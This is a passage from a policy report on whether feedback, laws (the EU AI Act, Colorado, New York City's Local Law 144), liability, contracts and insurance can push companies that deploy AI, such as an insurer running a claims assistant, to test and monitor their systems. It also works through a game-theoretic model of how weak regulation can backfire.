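The difference in evidence is more serious. A doctor who receives feedback on prescribing aspirin after heart attacks can look up randomised trials in which it cut deaths from vascular disease by 15%. The insurer has no comparable evidence that a particular test set or sampling rate prevents harm, and no agreed figure for how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. It therefore lacks the standard that an audit in Cochrane's sense requires.

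An insurance trade association could put the same 200 questions about common policy terms to every member's AI assistant, then tell each insurer its error rate, the error rate of the best tenth of members, and the three kinds of question it should fix first. The message should go to the person who can change the assistant's instructions, preferably from a claims manager they know. This approach uses the features that seem to make feedback work for doctors, but nobody has tested it on deployers. It would also miss mistakes about clauses that only one insurer uses.

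Deployers have one advantage over doctors, who have to remember the guideline with every patient. An insurer can set its assistant once to pass every apparent exclusion to a handler, and the setting then applies to all 10,000 conversations a month. The medical evidence is therefore less relevant to decisions that software can carry out than to work that people must keep doing, such as reading the flagged conversations and rerunning the tests.

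Outside inspection might keep that work going, but the medical evidence is mixed. *The association between first-time accreditation and the delivery of recommended care* found that patients in the Faroe Islands were more than twice as likely to receive every item of recommended care after hospitals went through their first accreditation, an outside review against set standards. For heart failure patients, the likelihood seemed to fall. The study compared care in 2012 and 2013 with care in 2017 and 2018 and had no control group, so it has the same weakness as Matching Michigan.

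Feedback also needs continued funding. *Rebuilding A&F in general practice* (2026), from EMPHN, a primary care organisation in Melbourne, reports that Australia wound down two national programmes that gave family doctors reports on their own prescribing and practice, and that doctors have noticed the loss. The programmes closed even though feedback to doctors has been tested in far more trials than anything yet proposed for AI deployers.

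## Can laws and contracts make deployers adopt safety practices?

Doctors who read a feedback report and change nothing usually face no consequences. Laws, contracts and insurance policies can attach consequences to ignoring advice, and several governments have tried this with AI. Most of their laws apply to the companies that build models. The few that apply to deployers mainly require notices, records and human oversight, and hardly any require deployers to measure how often their AI is wrong.

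| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, AI literacy | All providers and deployers | Take steps to develop their staff's understanding of AI | February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, model rules | Providers of general-purpose models | Document the model for companies that build on it | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | For deployers: oversight, monitoring, logs, incident notices | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
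| California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents | January 2026 in California, January 2027 in the others |
| Colorado | Companies that use automated tools in important decisions about people | Notices, records, some human review | January 2027 |
| New York City | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly bias audit of hiring software | July 2023 |

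### What EU law asks of deployers

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, keeps its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit, or setting prices for life and health insurance. *Article 26*, published on the European Commission's website, requires deployers of these systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the regulator and stop using it. They must report serious incidents immediately.

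This covers a good deal of monitoring and part of incident response. It doesn't require a deployer to write test cases, measure the error rate on its own data or decide how many errors are too many. Deployers monitor according to the provider's instructions, so if those are vague, a deployer can do very little and still comply. A financial institution subject to EU rules on internal governance meets the monitoring duty by following those rules, which it has to do anyway.

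The home insurer's claims assistant probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not disputes over home insurance claims. The insurer would still have to meet the duty on AI literacy, which originally meant doing its best to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. The amendments of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, require companies only to "take measures to support" that understanding and don't set a specific level, so an hour's online course would probably be enough.

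The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the technical standards that companies would need in order to show compliance weren't ready. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those inside regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A company that buys early could therefore avoid the duties for years, unless replacing a retired model counts as a significant change.

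Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must assess the effects on people's rights before they first use a high-risk system. The amendments require the EU's AI Office to write a questionnaire for this, including an automated tool to help fill it in. This will save small deployers a lot of work, but it also makes it easy to produce an assessment without learning anything from it.

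### What model providers owe to those who build on their models

Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose models (its term for foundation models) to explain a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which are mostly technical facts, such as the model's intended tasks, licence and accepted inputs, and don't include test results. A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers a standard form for this information and has chapters on copyright and severe risks. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

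A company that gets too little information can complain to the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The software firm that built the insurer's assistant could use this channel, but the insurer couldn't because it only bought the finished product.

The amendments give more help to a company that turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. That company takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must give it technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to provide these if it has clearly prohibited changing its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably add that prohibition to their terms.

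A firm that fine-tunes a model rarely takes on the duties of a model provider. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes July 2025 guidance from the European Commission on when modifying a model makes a firm a provider. The guidance sets an indicative threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on 5,000 old claims conversations uses far less than that, even though it can weaken the model's refusals.

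### American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier AI developers. New York's law covers those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Such a law does not cover a regional insurer or its contractor.

Colorado went further in 2024 and passed the first broad American law on companies that deploy high-risk AI. The law would have required them to run risk-management programmes, but it never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original law was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law covers automated tools that influence consequential decisions about people. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarizes the remaining requirements as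 transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

A person who gets an adverse decision can correct wrong information about themselves and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. Many of the industries most likely to use such tools are exempt, according to EPIC, a privacy group, and only the Attorney General can enforce the law. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that a court challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law's start beyond 1 January 2027.

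Human review would help the policyholder with the flooded kitchen if the law covered that decision. But the company will learn how often its tool fails only if it counts the decisions that reviewers overturn.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available evidence on whether a legal duty to test works, because it has required some deployers to test their software since July 2023. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, and penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

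The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

Few employers published anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that researchers found only 19 audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates.

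More than 5% of employers may have obeyed the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if it counts for more than any other factor in the decision or overrides a person's judgement, so an employer whose managers read CVs alongside the tool's scores can conclude that it is exempt. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

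The city did little to find out which. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one that seemed to be breaking the law. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

Even a published audit may not tell an applicant much. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may also use records that the software's vendor has pooled from several employers. If an audit does find a disparity, this law doesn't require the employer to do anything about it.

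Pooling audit results across jobs can hide a large bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. A hiring tool passes 50 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 50 women for the second. The ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher is 0.6 in each job. But 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women pass overall, so the pooled ratio is 1.0. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues for measuring each position separately. Hospital groups have a similar problem when one test at their largest hospital counts for all the others.

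The law's design explains much of the New York result. An employer with a bad ratio may fear that publishing it will bring a discrimination lawsuit, which would probably cost far more than a few fines, and it can avoid publishing by deciding that the law doesn't cover it. A law with a clear scope, regular inspections and a duty to fix what the audit finds might do much better. No city or state has yet tried that combination on deployers, so the New York result is strong evidence against laws designed like New York's but only weak evidence against other kinds.

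### Regulate the developer, the modifier or neither?

One reason to place legal duties further up the supply chain is that thousands of deployers are hard to supervise. Williams and colleagues compare three options for firms that modify foundation models: regulate those firms directly, make the original developers responsible for limiting the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law.

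Direct regulation would let a regulator step in against a firm that had made a model dangerous, and honest firms would know what to do. But the cost would fall hardest on small companies, some of which would leave the market, or ignore the rules if they expected no inspection. If every firm that modified a model had to write a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use), the quality of the cases might also suffer, because regulators would have less time to read each one and there might not be enough experts to write them.

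Rules for the original developers would apply to few companies and build on work that many of them say they already do, such as monitoring customers for breaches of the terms of use and limiting fine-tuning. A regulator could also require developers to vet customers, test what modifications might do, and leave a margin of safety for changes they can't foresee.

Williams and colleagues list several objections to this option. The regulator would have no direct power over the firm that did the damage. A developer might set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent from doing. Developers might protect themselves by banning useful modifications, or keep customers' conversations longer to monitor them. Most of these controls wouldn't work on open-weight models.

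Liability works without anyone having to list the risks in advance. A firm that carelessly causes harm has to pay for it, but the victim has to prove the carelessness, and the firm holds most of the evidence. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the sum is too small to persuade a company to spend 600 hours a year on testing and monitoring. Liability also doesn't help the insurer's policyholders if they believe a wrongful refusal is correct, because they have no reason to sue.

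Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, and duties for the original developers whenever governments regulate them. They recommend that governments then track harm from modified models and, if enough appears, add duties only for firms that knowingly weakened a regulated model's safeguards or had other reasons to think their changes had made it unacceptably risky. These firms would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

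This order makes sense for the dangers they have in mind, such as help with weapons. It helps much less with an insurer that only uses a model, because no rule for developers will make anyone read the 2019 flood clause.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A rule aimed only at the downstream firm can also reduce the effort of the firm upstream. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a game between two companies. A developer goes first and brings a product's safety up to some level, β₀. A specialist then adapts the product and raises its safety to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Their profits are:

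Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without any rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because adding more would cost it more than the extra revenue it would receive. The product's total safety is then 0.50.

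Now the government requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.38. The product is already at 0.50, but the developer can now stop spending on safety, knowing that the law will make the specialist reach 0.38 alone. The developer's revenue falls to 0.19, but it no longer has any costs, so its profit rises slightly. The specialist still makes a small profit and stays in business. The product's safety falls to 0.38.

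| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

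In this example, only a minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping. A higher one improves safety, though most of the burden falls on the specialist. Rules for both companies work best, and both earn more than with no rule. The companies couldn't reach that result through a simple promise, because once the developer had brought the product to 0.50, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75.

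The table uses formulas from Laufer and colleagues but keeps the revenue split fixed. In their worked example, the companies renegotiate the split after a rule sets a minimum safety level of 0.49, and safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. They prove that in this one-dimensional game, some weak rule for the specialist will lower safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. Simulations that added performance as a second quality showed the same effect.

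The result depends on several assumptions, some of which don't fit AI deployment well. The two companies' safety work has to be interchangeable, so that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. That might be true of filtering abusive messages, but it isn't true of the flood clause, which the developer never worked on, or of weapons, where an insurer couldn't fill the gap. The developer must also know about the rule and find it worth responding to, but a developer that sells one model to thousands of companies in many countries is unlikely to weaken that model because Colorado regulates some of them. The analysis also assumes strict penalties, which New York City's experience suggests can't be taken for granted.

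A weak rule can backfire only if customers are also willing to pay for safety. An insurer may save money when its assistant wrongly refuses claims, so without a rule it might do nothing to prevent those refusals, and a weak rule would then have no effort to reduce. The risk of backfiring is therefore greatest for the kinds of safety that developers already provide and customers already value, and smallest for the local failures that worry policyholders most.

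### Contracts, insurance and public purchasing

Customers can demand safety practices in their contracts without waiting for a law. Williams and colleagues note that a contract can also move the cost of a failure from one company to the other, and a small insurer that rents a model has to accept the developer's standard terms. Lawmakers have begun to regulate these contracts. The amended EU Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The requirement covers free open-weight models but exempts other free tools. Colorado's new law voids contract clauses that would shield a company from the cost of its own discriminatory use of automated tools, according to Mondaq.

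An insurer has power over the software firm that built its AI assistant, and a large employer that buys cover from the insurer has some power over both. This kind of pressure has worked in security, where, for example, a wealth manager made its advisory firms get Cyber Essentials certificates. But a trial in Bangladesh suggests a limit, because buyers' checks improved only the factories that were already well managed. Similarly, a customer that demands test results will probably get them from a software firm with competent testers, but a firm without such testers may send a well-written policy instead.

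Insurers could charge firms more for bad safety practices, but a discount alone is unlikely to cover the cost of good ones. Suppose cover for AI mistakes costs a 200-person firm $10,000 a year, and good monitoring earns a 20% discount. The firm would save $2,000 but spend $24,000 on monitoring, assuming it takes 600 hours of staff time at $40 an hour. Insurers would have more effect by refusing to cover firms that don't monitor their AI. Some of the industry is taking a cruder approach. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A firm with that exclusion has more to lose from a mistake but gets no advice on how to avoid one.

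Other policies reward testing more directly. Since 2025, Armilla, a start-up, has arranged cover through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI system performs much worse than it did at the start. Someone has to measure the system's performance before the cover begins. But underwriters have few past claims to learn from, so they can't yet tell which precautions reduce losses. Until they can, many will rely on application forms, and a firm's statement on a form that it monitors its AI may be no more reliable than the same answer in a survey.

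Governments are large deployers and can set rules for their own purchases. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and train the people who oversee it. These requirements come closer to covering all three safety practices than the EU's rules for deployers do. Evidence of how well agencies have complied is hard to find, and outsiders can't scan for compliance as they can for unfixed software flaws. European public bodies must not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database, but registration doesn't show that the system works.

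Buyers and underwriters could make it harder for firms to adopt practices only on paper by asking for evidence that only the practice itself produces. A customer could ask the insurer how many conversations its staff read last month and how many contained mistakes, when it last rehearsed switching the assistant off, and what the three newest cases in its test set are and why each was added. A firm that does the work could answer in ten minutes. A firm that doesn't could invent the answers, but lying to a customer in writing is riskier than signing a vague policy. The person asking would need to know enough about testing to be suspicious of a firm that had never found a mistake.
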